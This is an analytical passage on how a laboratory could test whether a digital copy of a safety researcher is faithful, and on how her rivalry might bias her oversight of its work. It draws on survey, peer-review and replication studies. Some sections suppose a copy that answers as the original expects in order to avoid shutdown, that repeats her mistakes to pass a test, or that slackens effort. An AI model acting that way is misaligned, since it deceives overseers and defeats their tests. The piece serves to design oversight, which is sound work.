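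In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by using Dutch people's answers from before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers. The best duplicates gave exactly the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 48% for a model that knew nothing about the person. Their advantage was much larger in matching the overall spread of answers to each question. They did worst on people with rare patterns of answers.

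This matters for Ruth because the laboratory is copying her for the views she doesn't share with most of her field. Suppose she agrees with the field on 80 questions out of 100. A duplicate that always gave the field's usual answer would score 80% but be wrong on all 20 questions where she disagrees. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites evidence that duplicates are more predictable from a few profile variables than the people they represent, so a duplicate of Ruth might well resemble a typical safety researcher more than she does.

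An emulation of her brain could do far better than these language models. But the laboratory should score it against a baseline, such as a colleague's guesses at her answers, and look separately at the questions where she disagrees with her field.

### Models of living researchers

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes modeling a living person by giving a language model a very long list of facts about them, then improving the list as the person comments on the results. Alexey Turchin, who works on digital immortality, made such a model of himself. *Sideloading* rates the model, after about a month's work, as 70% correct on facts, 20% accurate on "vibe" (style and personality), and near zero on "brilliant insights" (valuable new ideas in the person's own manner). Language models have become much better at research since 2024, but a brilliant idea from a newer one might come mostly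 from the language model's own ability rather than from its imitation of Turchin.

In this method, the person being modelled helps build the model, corrects it and is one of the judges of its vibe. The corrections can include "be less rude" or "increase kindness threefold". If someone is ruder than they realise, telling the model to be less rude will make it less like them but may still raise its score.

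In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the essayist Gwern finds current models bad at imitating Gwern. Gwern thinks GPT-3 seemed to do it better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, although the newer model is far more intelligent and has seen much more of Gwern's writing. Gwern mostly blames the training that gives chatbots a fixed, helpful personality. Gwern has also founded a company to build something better, and so has an incentive to find fault with existing models.

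Gwern's proposed duplicate would ask its person whenever it was unsure and learn from every correction, so that it need never repeat a mistake. The person would be "an oracle defining the reward function", and if the person's values changed, the duplicate could ask about them. This seems right for questions that depend only on what the person wants, such as which invitations to accept. But Ruth could be wrong about whether her 2019 paper contains an error. If she wrongly corrected the duplicate for pointing out a flaw, it would learn never to raise that flaw again.

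People who want to emulate alignment researchers have informally suggested comparing the model's answers with the researcher's and asking the researcher to rate, on several scales, how good a substitute the model is. This is a reasonable start, because few other people know the researcher's thinking well enough to judge. However, judging whether the model answers as they would is different from judging whether it could do their job, and a researcher who is afraid of being replaced has a reason to rate it low on its ability to do the job.

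### What a high score leaves open

The questions in Park's survey had fewer than four possible answers on average. A research question has no such list, and if it is really new, nobody knows the right answer. The laboratory can compare the copy's answer with Ruth's only if she has already answered the question, in which case it isn't new to her.

With a digital duplicate, the laboratory could hold back something Ruth worked out in February but never published, and see whether the duplicate came up with it. This wouldn't work with an emulation, because it would remember the work. The laboratory could instead give Ruth and the emulation the same new problem and compare their first few attempts. But asking Ruth to solve the problem again two weeks later wouldn't show how consistent she is, because she would remember her first solution. The laboratory therefore can't apply the self-consistency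 correction to the work it cares about most.

The copy's answers also reveal little about its motives. Suppose it says, as Ruth would, that it should ask permission before using the training machines. It may believe this, or it may know that Ruth expects this answer and that a different one could get it switched off. More questions of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, because a sincere copy and a strategic one would give the same answers. The laboratory would learn more from what the copy did when it thought nobody was checking.

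A mismatch between the copy's answer and the person's does not show whether the copy has made an error or changed its mind. The same problem arises when people take a survey twice. If a participant read a persuasive article between the two surveys and changed their answer, the researchers would count this as inconsistency, though the participant had made no mistake. A third survey would help. Someone who answers yes, no and then yes again probably slipped the second time, while someone who answers yes, no and no has more likely changed their mind. The laboratory could also test the copy a third time and ask for its reasons each time, but a copy with faulty reasoning could still give the same wrong answer every time.

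### Diverging as the original would have

All the tests so far reward a copy for matching Ruth, but a copy that has lived a different life since March shouldn't match her on everything. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes that a copy should be free to diverge, provided it changes as the original would have in its place. Brunet compares this to the climate, which we can predict even though we can't predict the weather on a particular day next year. A copy can likewise keep its original's tendencies, though nobody can expect it to follow the same path for long.

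Brunet defines a person's "climate" as the probability of each response given the person's history and the present situation. So if the copy has read a paper that weakened its confidence in a test for deception, the laboratory should ask whether Ruth would have lost confidence after reading it too. Brunet calls it a "category error" to compare a copy's behaviour with what the original did six months later, because the original wouldn't have done the same thing again either.

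Suppose Ruth judges 100 grant proposals twice and reverses herself on 15. A copy that disagrees with her on 15 may match her judgments as closely as she does on a second reading. But if her reversals are scattered, and the copy's 15 disagreements all concern proposals to check a researcher's own earlier work, the copy has a tendency she lacks. So the laboratory has to look at which proposals the two disagree on, as well as how many.

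This is a much better standard than exact agreement, but it is hard to apply. If the laboratory had saved the copy's state in March, it could start five more copies from that state, give each different papers to read, and compare their views to see the range the copy might have reached. Ruth has lived through the months since March only once, so nobody can observe the range of views she might have reached. Brunet acknowledges this and says any estimate will depend partly on a model of the person.

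Brunet also suspects that some copies would have the wrong tendencies. A copy that knows its operators can undo the consequences of its actions may lose the caution and commitment of someone who has to live with them. Brunet proposes to test this conjecture by varying separately whether a copy believes it can be reset and whether anyone resets it.

Brunet knows of no study in which judges dealt with a duplicate for weeks or months to see when they could detect it. Brunet suggests using strangers, colleagues and people close to the original as judges. If Ruth had a husband, he might notice that the copy never held a grudge, which no survey would cover. He would also have some stake in the 2019 paper, but less than she does.

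If the laboratory asks only Ruth, the new standard leaves more room for her bias than the old one, under which anyone could check whether two answers matched. She now has to judge whether she could have come to believe, after three years' thought, that her most famous paper was wrong, and she may sincerely find that unimaginable.

### Who holds the answer key

Participants in the survey studies had no obvious reason to care how their duplicates scored. Ruth does, and the laboratory scores the copy against her answers. After seeing the copy's answer, she could change her own and call the change a clarification. If she wanted the copy to fail, she could answer carelessly the first time, making the copy less likely to match her. Or, when it reported the flaw in her paper, she could say that it no longer thought like her. This claim would be the hardest to challenge, because copies do drift and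 she might be right.

The copy has reasons to distort the test too. Suppose there are 100 questions, the pass mark is 97, and Ruth was wrong about five of them in March. The copy has since found the right answers to those five and agrees with her on the rest. If it reports what it believes, it scores 95 and the laboratory switches it off, but it can score 100 by repeating her mistakes. An honest copy does worse on this test the more of her mistakes it finds, so the laboratory would select for copies that learned nothing or hid what they had learned.

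For each question, the laboratory could remove much of this pressure by asking the copy both what Ruth would have said in March and what it thinks now, and scoring only the answer about March. The copy could then report that Ruth would have called the 2019 paper sound, say that it now thinks the paper is flawed, and still pass, so it would no longer have to choose between honesty and survival. Someone other than Ruth would assess its new opinion. This makes the test less demanding, because a copy could remember how Ruth thought without still thinking that way, and a good digital duplicate might predict her answers as an outside observer would.

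To score the answers about March, the laboratory needs a record that Ruth wrote in March and gave to somebody else to keep, so that she can't change her answers later to embarrass the copy or agree with it. She should also answer every question twice before the copying, two weeks apart, so that the laboratory knows how consistent she is without the copy's influence.

Sealed answers cover only the questions somebody thought to ask in March, and Ruth might reply to one hastily, as Dennett did when he answered the question about robots with a joke. A single answer also makes every other answer look wrong, including ones she might easily have given. She could instead seal a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of approving a proposal and a 30% chance of rejecting it. This would suit Brunet's standard better, though people may not predict themselves very well.

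If Ruth judges the copy's work after seeing it, she can assess anything it produces, including research nobody foresaw. She may also recognise a surprising answer as one she could well have given, which no sealed record would reveal. But by then the copy's arguments may have persuaded her, or she may know how the answer would harm her interests.

The laboratory could measure how much seeing the copy's answers changes Ruth's own. She could seal her answers to 200 questions, then answer them again two weeks later after seeing the copy's answers to a random half. If she changes 19% of her answers where she hasn't seen the copy's, about the rate in Park's survey, and 30% where she has, seeing the copy's answers probably accounts for the extra 11 percentage points. The laboratory could then check whether those changes moved her towards the copy or away from it, and whether she moved away mainly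 when the copy had criticised her work.

For questions that nobody asked in March, the laboratory could mix the copy's answers with colleagues' answers and passages from Ruth's old emails, remove the names, and ask her which ones she could have written. If she insists that she could never have written a passage from her own emails in which she doubted the 2019 paper, the laboratory should give little weight to her verdict when the copy expresses the same doubt.

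## Judges who compete with the people they judge

Even if the copy passes every test of likeness, Ruth still has to oversee its work, and she may want to prove the same theorem and get the credit for it. Nobody has overseen a copy of themselves, but scientists routinely judge their rivals' papers and grant proposals, and a few studies have measured how fairly they do it.

### Marking down a rival's drawing

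Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, built a game that imitated academic publishing on a small scale. According to The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 people drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round they also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, and pictures with high scores went on display. In one version of the game, each displayed picture earned its maker a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the successful artists divided the reward, so a reviewer who let a rival's picture in could expect a smaller share.

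Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but it made the reviewing less fair. Although reviewers didn't know who had made each picture, they knew which ones were entered in the same exhibition as their own, and a number of them deliberately gave those pictures low scores. Reviewers also agreed with each other less.

The researchers also had 620 people outside the game rate the pictures. Reviewers in the competitive version rejected more pictures, but the displayed pictures were no better on average, because the reviewers also rejected more good ones. Without competition, reviewers accepted more poor pictures. So appointing a judge who isn't competing would not guarantee good judgement either.

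The players competed for small sums with pictures they had only just drawn, so the game is a poor guide to how biased Ruth would be after six years on one proof. But it does suggest that if competition makes their ideas more varied, the laboratory might want Ruth and the copy to compete, as long as neither of them judges.

### Most people cheat less than they could

Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, gave participants an even stronger temptation. They put 140 people into groups of five and gave them three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper. Everyone then scored all five lists, including their own, from 0 to 10, and the person with the highest total won about $50. The best way to win was to give yourself 10 and everyone else 0.

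Only eight people did that. On average, participants gave themselves 7.14 and their rivals 4.32. Dufwenberg and colleagues treat the gap as cheating, though some of it may be sincere vanity. The scores were still fairly informative. By a separate measure of creativity, the person with the most creative list won 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the person with the least creative list never won.

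Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that people show this restraint because they dislike being seen as cheats. If so, Ruth would be fairest where colleagues could easily check her verdict, and least fair about long proofs that few people can follow. The experiment doesn't confirm this. Some groups knew in advance that everyone would see the separate ranking at the end, but this made no significant difference to how often the best list won.

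In a 2010 experiment, people stuffed and addressed envelopes and then assessed their rivals' output. Participants often understated it, but only slightly. People who expected their own output to be understated worked less, and this was the larger problem. Ruth's copy might likewise put little effort into a result if it expects her to reject it, and the laboratory would never find out what more effort would have produced.

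Judging rivals seems to do less harm when there are many of them. Since 2021, most astronomers who apply for time on ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, have had to supply a reviewer from their own team, who ranks ten other proposals. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared this system with the expert panels it replaced, using more than 160,000 reviews. The broad pattern of winners and losers by region, gender, experience and other factors was largely the same under both systems.

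But each ALMA applicant competes with about 1,600 others, so marking down ten of them barely helps, whereas Ruth has one rival. A study of broad patterns could also miss a few reviewers who marked down their closest competitors. ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers at the same time, so nobody can say how much hiding the names contributed.

Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Applicants as reviewers*, evaluated a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation in which applicants and an ordinary panel judged the same 140 proposals. The applicants chose ten and the panel chose eleven, but only three proposals were on both lists. (Choosing at random would produce an average overlap of about 0.8.) RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* adds that eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage. Even without rivalry, two groups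 of honest reviewers might have disagreed almost as much, because differences between individual reviewers accounted for 20% of the variation in the applicants' scores, and differences between the proposals for only 9%.

### Reviewers who know the author

Ruth is also the closest associate the copy could have, and she may be too kind to it. *Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2023) studied nearly 8,000 submissions to an economics journal whose reviewers knew who the authors were. It compared different reviewers' opinions of the same paper, so the paper's quality could not explain the differences. Reviewers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be positive if they had attended the same PhD programme as an author, 3.7 points more likely if they had been colleagues, and nearly 10 points more likely if they had written papers together.

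Other close reviewers are unusually harsh. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a study in which the harshest criticism often came from the reviewers who knew the subject best. So the laboratory can't tell from Ruth's closeness to the copy whether she will favor it or judge it too harshly.

Ignoring Ruth would also be unwise. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the extra knowledge slightly outweighed the bias. Excluding the closest reviewers would have lowered the quality of the funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017). Li measured quality by later citations, which is a rough measure. Ruth is probably both better informed and more biased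 than those reviewers.

### How a stake moves the bar

Suppose that accepting a correct result is worth 10 to the laboratory, accepting a wrong one costs it 20, and rejecting a result is worth 0. If p is the chance that a result is correct, a neutral judge should accept it when

10p − 20(1 − p) > 0

This simplifies to 30p > 20, so the judge accepts anything with more than a 67% chance of being correct.

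Suppose Ruth cares about the laboratory's interests as much as a neutral judge would, but also loses 4 whenever the copy gets credit for a correct result. A correct result is then worth only 6 to her, so she wants more certainty before she accepts a result. If she gains 4 instead, because her name will be on the paper too, a correct result is worth 14 and she will need less certainty.

| Ruth's private stake | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | She accepts when p is above |
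|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −20 | 20/30 = 67% |
| Loses 4 when the copy gets credit | 6 | −20 | 20/26 = 77% |
| Gains 4 from shared credit | 14 | −20 | 20/34 = 59% |

If a lemma has a 72% chance of being correct, accepting it is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 20 = 1.6 to the laboratory. Accepting it is worth 0.72 × 6 − 0.28 × 20 = −1.28 to Ruth as a rival, so she rejects a result that the laboratory should use.

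A second lemma has a 62% chance of being correct. Accepting it is worth 0.62 × 10 − 0.38 × 20 = −1.4 to the laboratory, so the laboratory should wait. But it is worth 0.62 × 14 − 0.38 × 20 = 1.08 to Ruth as a co-author, so she accepts it.

A judge could be too harsh on a rival's work or too lenient on a joint paper without being dishonest, just by reading the rival's lemma one more time than she would read a colleague's, or the joint paper one time fewer.

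Ruth would reject both lemmas as a rival and accept both as a co-author, so the laboratory can't tell from her verdicts which lemma is better. A neutral judge would accept only the better one.

The laboratory could allow for Ruth's stake if it knew what it was. If she is losing credit and accepts a result anyway, her acceptance is unusually strong evidence for it, because she accepts such results only when they have more than a 77% chance of being correct. If she would share the credit and still rejects a result, her rejection is unusually strong evidence against it. But she may have both kinds of stake at once. A joint paper could bring her half the credit for a theorem and also show that her 2019 paper was wrong. Outsiders who can't tell which stake is stronger learn only that anything she accepts has more than a 59% chance of being correct, and anything she rejects less than a 77% chance.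 Her verdicts are still useful for results that are obviously good or bad, but much less useful for borderline ones, where the laboratory most needs a judge.

### When both of them are wrong

In these examples Ruth sets her bar in the wrong place but estimates the chance correctly. A mistake she shares with the copy makes the estimate itself wrong. Suppose the copy's proof uses the lemma they both remember wrongly from Ruth's student days. She gives the proof a 90% chance of being correct, while a mathematician who learned the subject elsewhere would rightly give it 40%. Accepting the proof is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 to the laboratory, an expected loss five times as large as that from wrongly rejecting the first lemma. Ruth accepts it whatever her stake, because 90% is above all three bars.

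Rivalry tends to make Ruth disagree with the copy, and somebody may notice and ask why. A shared mistake makes them agree, which outsiders could easily take for confirmation. The laboratory could tell the two problems apart by showing her the same faulty lemma in a stranger's proof. If she objects to it there but not in the joint paper, her stake in the paper is probably affecting her judgment. If she accepts it in both, she probably has a blind spot.

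There is less direct evidence about shared mistakes than about rivalry. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* conjectures that reviewers are more supportive of papers that share their working assumptions. The kindness Carrell and colleagues found towards authors from the same PhD programme could come from loyalty or from having learned the same assumptions. If it comes from the assumptions, hiding the author's name would not remove it.

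### Changing the stake or changing the judge

Of the possible remedies for Ruth's rivalry, removing her reason to compete has the most direct experimental support. In the Art Exhibition Game, reviewers were fairer when rewards were fixed than when they were shared. The laboratory could fix the rules for credit before Ruth is copied. If this reduced her loss from 4 to 1, her bar would fall from 77% to 20/29, or 69%, which is close to neutral. But giving her half the credit could lower it too far, to 59%. The experiment also involved only money. The laboratory can guarantee Ruth's salary, but not that her colleagues will admire her as much if the copy wins.

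UKRI, which funds research in Britain, stops applicants from judging the people they compete with. Its *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review* (2026) divides applications into two pools, and applicants in each pool review only applications from the other, so their scores can't affect the ranking of their own application. Moderators also look for reviewers who consistently give low scores without good reasons, and may have those reviewers' own applications rejected.

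If the laboratory had copied several researchers, each could oversee someone else's copy. The laboratory should not let two researchers judge each other's copies, just as UKRI avoids having two applicants review each other, because they could trade favours. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, members of six research laboratories solved problems and reviewed each other's solutions. In the open version of the game, each solution a player accepted raised by about 2% the chance that the player's own next solution would be accepted. Swapping copies would also waste some of what Ruth knows about her own, and UKRI has not yet evaluated how its scheme works in practice.

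The evidence for hiding the copy's name is weaker. The reviewers in the Art Exhibition Game didn't know whose pictures they were marking down, and the ALMA figures can't separate the effect of hiding names from the effect of changing reviewers. Ruth would also recognise a proof that began in her own notebook. Blind comparison might work for routine results that any of her colleagues could have produced.

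The laboratory could also use names to measure her bias. With her agreement, it could ask her to judge 100 routine results, with the copy's name on a random half and a colleague's name on the rest. If she accepted 30 of the 50 with the colleague's name and only 20 of the 50 with the copy's, most of the difference would probably be due to the name. The test would be weak evidence of how she would treat a proof of the theorem.

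Outside referees could deal with both the rivalry and the shared mistakes, provided they trained somewhere else. But they would know less than Ruth, and a single referee isn't very reliable. Even in the game with the six laboratories, where each solution was either right or wrong, 39% of the solutions that reviewers rejected were correct and 22% of those they accepted were wrong. The laboratory would need several referees for any important result, which would be slow and expensive if the copy worked five times as fast as they did. It could reserve them for borderline results and for anything that affected Ruth's reputation.

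Ruth should not choose the referees. The Conversation reports that when journals let authors suggest reviewers, some suggested accomplices, or themselves under secret accounts. An honest person can also cause trouble by holding too many roles. Baccini and De Nicolao (2021) re-examined an experiment that compared expert reviews of articles with scores based on journal rankings. The two methods agreed unusually well in economics and statistics, where the same group of scholars had produced the journal ranking, managed the reviews and formed the panels that set the final scores. The high agreement was mainly a result of those panels. If Ruth wrote the criteria for accepting results, picked the referees and settled their disputes, their agreement with her would mean very little.

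### The original as a witness

Li said that funders would like to tell the best-informed reviewers "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest", but that this was much harder to arrange than excluding them. One way to try this with Ruth is to let her give evidence but not decide. She could tell the referees what a line in the notebook meant, which approaches she had already tried, or what she believed in March, though sealed answers would be better evidence of her beliefs then. The copy could comment on her account, since it has the same memories. If Ruth gives a counterexample to a lemma, the referees can check it whatever her motives, whereas if she only says that the lemma fails, they have to take her word for it.

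People who repeat published experiments have a similar problem with the original authors, who know the work best and have the most to lose if a replication fails. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) was designed to test whether the original authors' help makes a difference. It repeated a 1994 study in which Americans who had thought about their own deaths showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. The project recruited 21 American labs and divided them at random. About half had to design their own version from the published article, without expert advice. The others followed a procedure based on long discussions with several of the original authors.

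Neither group of labs reproduced the effect. In the final paper, which includes 17 labs and 1,550 participants after exclusions, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) call the results "non-diagnostic" about the value of involving the original authors. Good advice can't help a lab find an effect that doesn't exist. Lakens (2022), in *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies*, gives the overall estimate as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, analysed the data in many ways, and most of their analyses counted against the effect. So the laboratory can't learn from Many Labs 4 whether Ruth's advice would improve the checking of the copy's work.

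It does show how to get advice from interested people without letting them decide the outcome, because the original authors only helped to design the test. Lakens also took part in a project on whether people respond faster when the movement they have to make matches the one in a sentence they are reading. Before collecting any data, the team, including the original authors, agreed that an effect of less than 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory. The results were below that threshold.

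Ruth could do the same when the copy challenges her 2019 paper. Before anyone ran a new test, she would help to design it and state which result would show that she was wrong. She would find it harder to call the test unfair afterwards, and the referees would still benefit from her knowledge. The challenge deserves a proper test even if she is certain of the paper. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), only 151 of 274 published claims held up when researchers repeated the work. The rate for research on AI deception may be higher or lower.

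The best evidence that a judge can learn from an interested party comes from ICML 2023, a machine-learning conference. Authors who had submitted several papers ranked them from best to worst. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) notes that combining these rankings with the reviewers' scores gave much smaller errors than the scores alone. An author who wants to praise all of their papers can't do so in a ranking.

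The laboratory could ask Ruth to rank the copy's results in the same way, from most to least likely to be correct, and leave the referees to decide how many to accept. If rivalry makes her underestimate every result's chance of being correct by ten percentage points, her ranking will still match a neutral judge's. But if she resents one result, such as the finished theorem, she can still put it last.
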